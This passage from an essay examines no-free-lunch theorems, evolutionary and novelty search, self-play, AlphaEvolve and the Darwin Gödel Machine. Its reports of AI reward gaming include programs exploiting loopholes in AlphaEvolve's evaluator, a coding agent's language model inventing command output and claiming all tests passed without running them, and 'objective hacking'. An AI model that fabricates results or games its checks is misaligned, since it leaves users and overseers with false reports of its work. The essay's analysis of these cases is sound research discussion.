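| Thompson's tone discriminator | Yes, with doubts about its reliability | Unconnected cells affect each other |
| Layzell's radio | Not as an oscillator | Nearby computers emit radio waves |

In the first six cases, people had written or loaded everything the search used, so premise 3 holds in its weak sense, which does not require them to know what they were supplying. The same cases count against premise 4. For example, the code of Feldt's simulator made an enormous force register as zero, but Feldt did not specify software that would tear an aircraft apart.

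The two circuits are a problem for premise 3 even in the weak sense. Thompson's computer held no description of the coupling between neighbouring cells, and Layzell had given his program no information about the other computers. Counting everything in the laboratory, including every radio wave, as "supplied by the designers" would avoid the problem, but premise 3 would then mean only that searches take place somewhere.

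Bird and Layzell use the radio to argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced a new kind of sensor, because a programmer has to state how each stimulus affects the simulated device and will include only stimuli that seem relevant. Layzell did simulate the circuits, including all the stray capacitance he expected to find in them, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. The argument is persuasive about sensors, but simulations can still surprise their designers. Sims's swimming creatures gained speed by twitching small body parts very fast, because his simulator's errors in calculating motion added up to free energy. Sims did not know that his code implied this result.

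### What solicited anecdotes can support

The collection is good evidence that such outcomes occur, because the people who ran the experiments tell the stories themselves and many cases come with videos or earlier publications. It is weak evidence of how often they occur, because researchers remember odd runs better than ordinary ones, only some of them answered the call, and the organisers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the runs in which a fitness function produced just what its author expected. Lehman and colleagues refer to the "ubiquity" of surprising outcomes, which their method can't establish, though they also suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common they are.

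Surprise is also self-reported, and it depends on how hard someone thought beforehand. The paper rightly warns against hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event predictable once it has happened, but this doesn't settle whether a more careful experimenter would have foreseen the falling bodies. According to the paper, experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

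Several cases are ordinary software faults, such as a number rolling over to zero, and I think most readers would agree that these have little to do with creativity. They still count equally as evidence that optimisation can produce behaviour its designers did not specify, because the designers wrote the faulty code without intending its effects. They are much weaker evidence that a search can find something valuable its designers missed, for which the elbow-walking robot and the spinning robots are better examples.

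Retellings can also exaggerate results. In the collection's version, Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of the individual chip. Thompson, however, reported that the circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C that it had been exposed to during evolution, and began to make small errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. He did not try a second chip in that experiment.

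### Language models as the source of variation

In the older experiments, mutations were random changes to numbers, bits or code. In many recent systems, a language model, which has learned to write prose and programs from large amounts of text, proposes the changes instead. The best known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. The language model rewrites some of the better programs, and selection then works as in any evolutionary algorithm.

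Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The rule for scoring objects is fixed, but the same program's score can change, because the best object becomes harder to improve on as the search progresses.

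The team set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly, so their results, unlike the anecdotes, show how often the system succeeded. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, told the magazine that an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. The team got comparable results in a day or two, often outside their fields. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an independent open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the approach does not depend on Google's software.

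One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one face re-enter at the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the challenge is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

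p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and a vaguer remainder, so the gain is small, but none of the mathematicians had the new construction beforehand. They wanted a smaller set and got one they had not foreseen.

Some of the information came from the users. On a related problem about Nikodym sets, which should also be as small as possible, Georgiev and colleagues first gave no hints, and AlphaEvolve found sets of size q² − O(q log q) in a plane of q² points. Here O(q log q) means at most a constant multiple of q log q. They then told it that size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible. It almost immediately found sets that left out a multiple of q^(3/2) points, and eventually reached the stated size. If q is 10,201, then q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000. The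 hint supplied active information, in Dembski and Marks's terms, but it gave only the size of a better set and not a way to build one.

The language model is another source. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction was very close to one in the literature, although the team had not given it the paper. The model may have learned the relevant ideas, or even that construction, from its training text. This makes premise 3 harder to assess than it was for Thompson's chip. People wrote the text, but most of them had never heard of AlphaEvolve, and its users could not say which passages had influenced the construction.

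AlphaEvolve's users also met the old problem of unwanted solutions scoring well. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs exploited loopholes in the evaluator to get high scores. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition such as positivity only at selected points, so a function could be negative between them. Terence Tao, another of the mathematicians, gives an example in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (2025). The team wanted polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it, but their first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A polygon with several vertices in almost the same place can pass such a check, because any other vertex is nearly the same distance from all of them.

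Setting up a problem took the mathematicians a few hours on average, but getting the evaluator right can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring that led to valid solutions, and that they worked out what they wanted partly by seeing the results.

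*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies the same kind of search to programs that write programs. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit code. The agent rewrites its own code to produce new versions. The system tests each version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen to produce the next versions, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The language model inside the agents never changes.

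After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had acquired a tool for changing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a language model choose the best. Programmers have used both ideas for years, and the researchers had deliberately started with a bare agent, so the tools can't have surprised them much. The path to the best agent was less predictable, as two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents.

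A higher score on one benchmark could also come from some peculiarity of its tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried the best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. That is fairly good evidence of a real improvement.

Later systems change other parts of the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, human-written rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

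Zhang and colleagues also ran their system on a different objective, scoring agents on how well they dealt with fabricated commands and results. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result, including a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. Some agents got better at detecting these fabrications, and the search eventually found ways to prevent them. But the researchers report a case of "objective hacking", in which an agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem.

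## Whether search against a fixed objective runs out of new behaviour

A search that produces one surprise may not produce another. Evolution against a fixed objective keeps changes that raise the score, and once no available change raises it, the population settles into small variations on its best member. Every search on a computer must eventually run out, because a finite machine has finitely many candidates. But Thompson's chip alone allowed 2¹⁸⁰⁰ circuits, so no real search gets near that limit. The practical worry is that searches stall long before then, often because of the objective.

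This worry does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all objectives. It concerns the particular objectives that people write down.

### Deceptive objectives

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from the exit of a maze. One corridor leads towards the exit but ends at a wall 1 metre short. The real way out starts in the opposite direction and takes the robot 15 metres from the exit before turning back. An engineer scores each robot by its straight-line distance from the exit when time runs out, and lower is better. A robot that drives into the dead end scores 1. A robot that has learned the first half of the real route scores 15, which is worse than the 10 it would score by standing still. Selection on this score keeps the first robot and discards the second, although the second is closer to solving the maze.

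An objective is *deceptive* if steps that improve the score lead a search away from the best-scoring candidates. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use a practical test and call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. They compare such problems to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together.

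The engineer could avoid the trap by measuring distance along the corridors, but she would have to know the way through the maze first. For harder problems, such as making a two-legged robot walk, nobody knows in advance which early attempts will lead to a solution. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* holds that, in general, the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score becomes as a guide.

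### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to stop scoring progress and reward robots for doing something new. Their method, *novelty search*, works like this:

1. Run each candidate and record a short description of its behaviour. In the maze, this is the place where the robot ended up.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
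3. Calculate the candidate's novelty as its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are those neighbours.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Breed from the candidates with the highest novelty, and repeat.

In the maze, the difference between two robots is the squared distance between the places where they stopped. Suppose three earlier robots stopped 9, 10 and 11 metres along a corridor, and novelty is the average difference from the two nearest of them (k = 2). A new robot that also stops at 10 metres has a novelty of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. One that stops at 2 metres has a novelty of (49 + 64)/2 = 56.5, even if it ends up further from the exit. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can end the search.

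Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots, each steered by a small neural network. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings, and changed only how it scored robots. One version scored the robot's distance from the exit, one scored novelty, and one assigned random scores. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

| Scoring | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
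|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs solved | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Distance from the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

In the medium maze, distance scoring took an average of 56,334 trials, about three times as many as the 18,274 for novelty. In the hard maze, distance scoring did no better than random scores, so the objective was useless as a guide there. (The paper gives three successes for distance scoring in the hard maze in one passage and four in a later one.)

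They also evolved a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 simulated seconds. Falling forwards covers some ground, so it is the same kind of trap that caught Sims's tall creatures. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for robots scored on distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best robot scored on distance. More than 40% of the runs scored on distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

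### Whether novelty is just another objective

Novelty is also calculated by a fixed program, so everything the search finds is still entailed by what people wrote and loaded. But an objective function, as defined for the dispatcher's van, gives each candidate one score, whereas a candidate's novelty score depends on what other candidates have done. The first robot to reach a corner scores highly and the tenth scores almost nothing, so a population cannot settle on one behaviour, because any behaviour scores poorly once it is common.

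A stronger reply is that people choose the behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley accept that it must suit the problem, just as a fitness function must. They described robots by where they stopped because they wanted the robots to reach a place. Describing them by how often they turned left would have rewarded turning that did not help them get there.

How Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour mattered less than one might expect. When they recorded 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one, novelty search did about as well. They also tried dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only four of 960 runs, spread across 24 grids, failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. The slowest grid, which had just 16 squares, took about three times as many trials as the original method.

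The search did much worse with one description of behaviour, which recorded only a robot's distance from the exit. Rewarding unusual distances solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It still did better than the failed objective, which used the same information, but distance alone could not distinguish a robot in the dead end from one equally far from the exit on the real route.

The maze's walls also helped novelty search. With the outer walls in place, a robot could reach new stopping places only by getting around obstacles, so the search ended up rewarding good steering. With two walls removed, robots could reach endless new places by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty search then succeeded only 5 times in 100 and distance scoring only 2, a difference too small to mean much.

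Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search is better in general. They expect it to do poorly on tasks such as classifying patterns, where no physics or walls limit what a candidate can do. It also does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one. They report that Mouret, who repeated the maze experiment with a different algorithm in 2009, found solutions fastest with novelty alone but got more exact ones by combining novelty with the objective.

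Novelty search also does not guarantee that new behaviour stays interesting. The search can continue after a robot has found the exit, producing robots that stop a few centimetres from where earlier robots stopped. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming.

### The skull that nobody could breed twice

*Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes a website where people breed pictures. A small network of mathematical functions draws each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. The site shows a visitor 15 pictures, she picks the ones she likes, and the program makes altered copies of their networks. She can publish a result, and anyone else can continue from it. Users bred pictures that look like a butterfly, a car and a skull, among many others, although the site as a whole had no target.

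Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set six of these pictures as targets. They used Picbreeder's algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the human visitor with a score for how closely a picture matched the target. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures.

| Target | Generations when first bred | Runs that matched it, out of 20 |
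|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The users' route to the skull involved about 1,100 pictures, at 15 a generation, while a single failed run tried 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a program comparing them with a skull would have scored them low. Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks. Copies of the crescent used about 20 functions on average, compared with 7 in the original, because the search had built up the likeness piece by piece.

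Woolley and Stanley argue persuasively that a poor measure of likeness does not explain the failed searches. They checked that the score could guide a search when the right network structure was given in advance, and 19 of 20 such runs succeeded on the simple pattern. They add that a stricter measure would make matters worse, since it would penalise the crescent and the doughnut even more. A score that gave credit for something other than likeness, such as symmetry, might do better, but someone would have to know beforehand that symmetry leads to skulls.

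The choice of targets is a more serious weakness. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull because a Picbreeder user had already bred it, without being asked to. If users started again from nothing, they would almost certainly not get the same skull either, as Woolley and Stanley acknowledge. So the experiment does not show that breeding without a target is a better way to get a skull. A fairer comparison would count how many interesting pictures each method produces, which is close to what Woolley and Stanley recommend in their discussion.

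Picbreeder also relied on thousands of human judgements about which images were worth keeping. It had no single objective, but these judgements continually gave the search information that a program scoring images by their likeness to a target did not have.

### A fixed rule and a changing opponent

A search can also keep its objective fixed while changing what it takes to do well on it. In *self-play*, a program improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. In checkers, for example, the rule for winning stays the same, but the opponent gets better, so a strategy that won earlier may later lose.

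People who use this method hope for an arms race in which each side keeps setting the other new problems. Lehman and Stanley list several ways the race can stop. Both sides may get stuck at mediocre play that neither can improve on. They may cycle through the same strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors do when each keeps switching to beat the other's last choice. Or one side may get so far ahead that the other always loses and has nothing to learn from.

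Some artificial worlds have no objective beyond survival and reproduction. In Tierra, where self-copying programs compete for the resources of a simulated computer, parasites appeared, then programs immune to them. In PolyWorld, simulated creatures began to flock and forage, though nobody had programmed them to. But according to Lehman and Stanley, innovation eventually slowed in both these worlds also, so removing the objective is not enough to sustain new behaviour.

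### Free lunches in self-play

Self-play also falls outside the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) proves that some methods of self-play do better than others even when averaged over all possible games. In its smallest example, a player has two moves and an opponent has two replies to each. Each of the four combinations gives the player a payoff of either 1/2 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible games. After some training, the player commits to one move, and an opponent who knows all the payoffs picks the reply that is worst for the player. A move is therefore worth the lower of its two payoffs.

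Suppose she tries each move once in training, both times against the opponent's second reply. The first move scores 1/2 and the second scores 1. The first move is then certain to be worth 1/2. The second is worth 1 if it also scores 1 against the untried reply, which happens in half of the games that fit her results, so it is worth 3/4 on average. Over all 16 games, a player who picks the move that scored higher in training averages 11/16, and one who picks the move that scored lower averages 9/16. If both break ties in the same way, the player who picks the lower-scoring move never does better in any game.

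As in Häggström's card game, the payoffs seen so far give no information about the unseen ones. But the example measures performance differently from the original theorem, which counts only the scores a search has collected. In self-play, performance depends on the reply that is worst for the player, which she may never have met. Each payoff she has seen for a move limits what that move can be worth, so a move that has already yielded 1/2 cannot be worth more than 1/2.

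How a player trains also affects her guaranteed payoff. In a game with ten moves, ten possible replies to each, and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an untrained player a guaranteed payoff of about 0.091 on average. Trying one reply to each move raises this to 0.100. Using the same ten trials to test every reply to a single move raises it to 0.123, because she then knows exactly what that move is worth and can drop it if it is poor.

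These gains are real but small, and they come from games whose payoffs have no pattern. Checkers and Go have many patterns, and a program plays them well far more because of those patterns than because of this effect. The result is also about performance, which can improve without any new behaviour.

Häggström doubted that co-evolution escapes the theorem because he thought a version for co-evolving species would be easy to devise, though he had not found one in the literature. Wolpert and Macready give one in their paper. They show that the theorem still holds when no champion goes on to face an opponent after training, provided that the same combination of strategies and population sizes never comes up twice. They consider the absence of such a later contest the usual situation in nature. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the free lunch comes from having to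 pick a champion for a later contest, which co-evolution alone does not require. In 2020, Wolpert still listed co-evolution among the areas where free lunches need more study.

### Move 37 and the hide-and-seek agents

The most famous surprise from a system trained by self-play came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where hardly any strong player would have, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play gave a probability of about one in 10,000 that a human would choose the move. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

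Nobody at DeepMind had foreseen the move, but they welcomed it because they wanted AlphaGo to win. It is harder to say how much self-play contributed to the move. AlphaGo had learned to imitate human games before it played against earlier versions of itself, and during a match it also searched ahead through possible continuations.

The hide-and-seek agents OpenAI described in 2019 are better evidence about whether self-play keeps producing new behaviour, because the researchers followed the whole course of training. Two teams played in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see any of them, the seekers earned it when they could see at least one hider, and neither team was rewarded directly for using the objects.

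At first the agents ran about and chased each other. Then the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades. The hiders responded by taking the ramps away before the seekers could move. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it was not on the floor. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes in place before the seekers could use them.

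The reward stayed the same, and each new strategy arose because the other team had made the old one fail. But the reported sequence ends with the locked boxes. With everything locked, the seekers had little left to use, and a longer arms race would probably have needed a more varied environment.

### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing new things, but they have long disagreed about what should count as new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The sequence is novel if an observer who stops learning at some point would find later products harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if the observer can improve her predictions by studying more of what the system produces.

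Random static on a television illustrates why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. A viewer cannot predict the next dot, but she soon learns that every pattern is equally likely. From then on, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static, so the static is learnable but not novel. Robots that stop at slightly different points in a maze could also fail to be novel to an observer who already knows that they can reach any part of it.

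People can also disagree about whether the same system meets the definition. Someone has to choose how to measure the observer's prediction errors, and that choice reflects what she finds interesting. A beginner at Go might keep learning from AlphaGo's games for decades, while a stronger program might learn nothing from them.

The paper predicts significant progress from combining open-ended search with foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents, combine the two. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents, so a search that bred only from the current best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, which is enough to show the value of keeping unpromising candidates but much too few to show that new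 behaviour would keep appearing.

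## The no-free-lunch theorem for learning and whether trained systems escape it

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine depend on language models, which developers train by gradient descent. A theorem that Wolpert published in 1996 covers gradient descent, which the no-free-lunch theorem for search does not. It deals with *supervised learning*, in which a program receives some inputs with their correct labels and then must label others. Spam filters learn this way, and so do language models in the first stage of training, where the input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next.

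In the theorem, a learning algorithm is any rule that turns a set of labelled examples into guesses about the remaining inputs, whether by training a neural network or by tossing a coin.

### Two bowls that nobody has tasted

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. The other two can be labelled liked or disliked in four ways, and the table shows how many of the two labels each of three rules gets right.

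| True labels of the last two kinds | "Both are bad" | "Both are tasty" | "Only the second is tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first rule continues the pattern of the six bowls and the second reverses it, but each gets one of the last two right on average. A rule's fit to the first six does not affect this average, so even a rule that got all six wrong would do as well.

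The theorem gives every labelling of the eight kinds equal weight, which is the same as tossing a fair coin to label each kind, much as in Häggström's proof for search. The first six results therefore don't help predict the last two. With k possible labels instead of two, every rule mislabels a fraction (k − 1)/k of the unseen inputs on average.

The tie holds only for inputs outside the training set. If the first six bowls counted too, a rule that remembered them would average seven right out of eight, and a rule that got them all wrong would average one. Wolpert leaves them out to measure generalisation, not memory. The tie also depends on how one counts mistakes. If the labels are ratings of 0, 1 or 2 and the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty is 2/3 for always guessing 1 and 5/3 for always guessing 0.

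So anyone who expects the seventh kind to be bad after six bad ones is relying on something besides the six bowls. Researchers call this *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well.

### Cross-validation and its reverse

Researchers often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*. They train each method on part of their data, test it on the rest, and keep the method that makes the fewest errors. Wolpert imagines a scientist who has the same data and candidate methods but keeps the one that makes the most errors. He calls this *anti-cross-validation*.

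Each scientist's whole procedure is a rule that turns data into guesses, so the theorem applies to both, and they do equally well on average. If the candidate methods for the oatmeal are "everything is bad" and "everything is tasty", the first scientist picks "everything is bad" and the second picks "everything is tasty". The table shows that they tie.

Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct problems on which the second scientist's method does better, and he can hardly imagine anyone preferring it. He thinks the preference for cross-validation reflects an assumption about which problems the world contains. Scientists argue about most such assumptions but not about this one, which nobody has managed to write down.

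### A preference for simple rules

"All oatmeal is bad" is a simpler rule than "all oatmeal is bad except the hot, bright, smelly kind". If simple rules are true more often than complicated ones, six bad bowls are some evidence that the seventh will be bad too.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) develop this idea in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They object that the uniform average rules out learning from the start. Under that average, even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow. They propose weighting problems by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of labels. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses would probably take a program about a million bits long. Their weighting, the Solomonoff prior, halves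 a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

Under this weighting, they prove that some algorithm gets fewer than half of the unseen labels wrong on average, provided that there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of them have labels. They call this result "extremely weak". They also describe an algorithm that always picks the simplest rule that fits the labelled data. If the true rule takes K bits to describe, and a small fraction θ of a large number n of inputs have labels, its error rate is at most about

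2K/(θn).

For a rule of 5,000 bits and ten million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, that is about 1%.

The labelled inputs have to be a fair sample. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the inputs are the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first digit. If a learner is given only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits these labels is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings. Choosing the training inputs at random usually avoids this. A more serious problem is that no computer can run the algorithm, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression software might approximate it.

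Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, asked whether real neural networks have a similar preference. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3, an early large language model, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and the larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than the much smaller ones did.

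GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues tested an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights and no training. They had it generate ten-digit binary sequences and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that repeats to form it. By this measure, 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks produced simple sequences far more often than coin tosses would, and trained networks did so even more often.

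They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. The network predicted well on new rows, even though its design should have been a handicap because neighbouring pixels in such images have no special connection. Its bias towards simple rules was enough to explain most of that success.

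These experiments are good evidence that a network can have a useful bias that its designers did not fit to the task. They are weaker evidence about how simple the world is, because published data sets probably contain more regularity than a random sample of questions would. People collect and publish a table of airline delays, for example, because they expect something in it to predict delays. A preference for simplicity also doesn't make a network good at every simple problem. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, fail at some simple problems with recursive structure.

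Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter assume a *prior*, a weighting that makes some problems likelier than others, and then show that some algorithms do better under it. The theorem allows this, and the same reply applies to the later experiments. Suppose "bad, bad" has a weight of 40% in the oatmeal table and each of the other three rows has 20%. These weights did not come from the six bowls. Under them, the rule "both are bad" averages 1.2 right answers and "both are tasty" averages 0.8.

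Lattimore and Hutter accept that simplicity is still a bias, but consider it universal because it favours no particular kind of structured problem. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) takes much the same view as Wolpert. A preference for simplicity gains nothing when averaged over all targets, but it can do much better than chance if one expects targets to be less complex than they could be.

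### Learning the bias from other problems

Perhaps nobody needs to assume a prior, because a system can learn one. In *pretraining*, developers train a system on a large, general body of data before adapting it to a particular task. In *meta-learning*, they train it on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster.

Suppose the person with the oatmeal has complete results from a hundred other kitchens, and in every one the first six kinds were bad and the last two were tasty. She will predict that the last two are tasty in this kitchen too, which most people would call sensible. The theorem still applies, because all the kitchens can be treated as one large problem with 101 × 8 = 808 inputs, of which 806 have labels. There are four ways to label the last two, and if every labelling of the 808 inputs has equal weight, every rule gets one of the two right on average. Pretraining makes the training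 set larger, but the theorem holds for a training set of any size that leaves some inputs out.

Wolpert makes the point with two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have usually done better. One observer predicts that Smith's will continue to do better, and another predicts that Jones's will do better from now on. The two observers are right equally often when averaged over all the ways the world could be, even if Jones has only ever offered blind search.

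A defender of learned priors can reply that real-world problems are not uniformly distributed, and that a system can learn the distribution they come from. Wolpert then averages over the distributions themselves, as he does for search. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, his 1996 paper concludes that, for any two learning algorithms, the first beats the second under as many distributions as the second beats the first. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the similar point, without the mathematics, that any procedure for choosing a procedure is itself a procedure.

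Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving every distribution over problems equal weight is also an assumption, as open to question as giving every problem equal weight. Wolpert puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that their algorithm suits the real distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that he should justify the uniform one, and that it is unclear what it would mean for the universe to draw learning problems at random.

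I think this objection refutes the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good, but it does not show that any particular algorithm is better. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also keep a weaker result that does not rely on averaging. For every rule that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well.

### Guarantees that depend on a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own response is to change what counts as a learning algorithm. In the theorem, a learning algorithm is a rule whose only input is the data. They argue that many standard methods have a second input, a *model*, the set of possible rules the user is willing to consider. The user's bias goes into the model, and one can then ask whether the method uses a given model well.

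Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the model contains M rules and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln M / 2n).

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. The reverse method, which picks the rule with the *most* training errors, ends up equally close to the worst rule in the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore consider it absurd to call the two methods equally justified. They give a similar guarantee for cross-validation and say they cannot imagine a condition that would allow a comparable proof for its reverse.

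Wolpert objects that this kind of guarantee usually counts errors on all inputs, including those in the training set, and that it holds the true labelling fixed while averaging over the data sets that someone might have drawn. A scientist, by contrast, knows her data but not the true labelling. Wolpert maintains that nobody can turn a result for a fixed labelling into one for a fixed data set without an assumption about which problems are likely.

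The guarantee and the theorem are consistent. If coin tosses decided the labels of a vast number of inputs, nearly all of the million rules would be wrong about half the time. The best rule would then be almost as bad as the worst, so a method that finds it would have no real advantage. The guarantee is useful only if the model contains a good rule, and it does not ensure this. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

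This account suits a statistician who chooses a small model for stated reasons. It fits today's neural networks less well, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that separating the method from the model is much more contentious in deep learning.

### Success outside the uniform average

The no-free-lunch theorem is a proven statement about an average over all problems, so the success of trained systems on particular problems cannot contradict it. These systems succeed because the problems people give them are not typical of all problems.

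There is strong evidence that real-world labels are not random. If coin tosses decided the labels, the probability of getting at least 90 of 100 unseen labels right would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for any learning algorithm. Spam filters and image classifiers routinely score that high. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets and found the labels far too compressible to be random. Wolpert himself wrote in 1996 that some algorithms do better than others in practice because the distribution is non-uniform.

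The remaining difficulty is the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Learnable patterns in past problems are a reason to expect them in future ones only if the future resembles the past, and no training run can prove that it does. People who learn from experience face the same problem, so it is not a weakness specific to machines.

### Who supplied the bias

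Premise 3 of the no-free-lunch argument, that the information behind a successful search came from the designers, also applies to learning. A learner that does well on unseen inputs must have a bias that suits those inputs, which raises the question of where the bias came from.

Premise 3 is most plausible for Sterkenburg and Grünwald's statistician, who writes down the set of rules she will consider. It is less plausible for the network that predicted airline delays. Its designers built in a preference for patterns that suit photographs, but the preference that helped with the delays was a general one for simple rules, which researchers had to discover by experiment. The designers supplied that preference in the sense that it follows from the network they built, but they did not choose it to predict delays.

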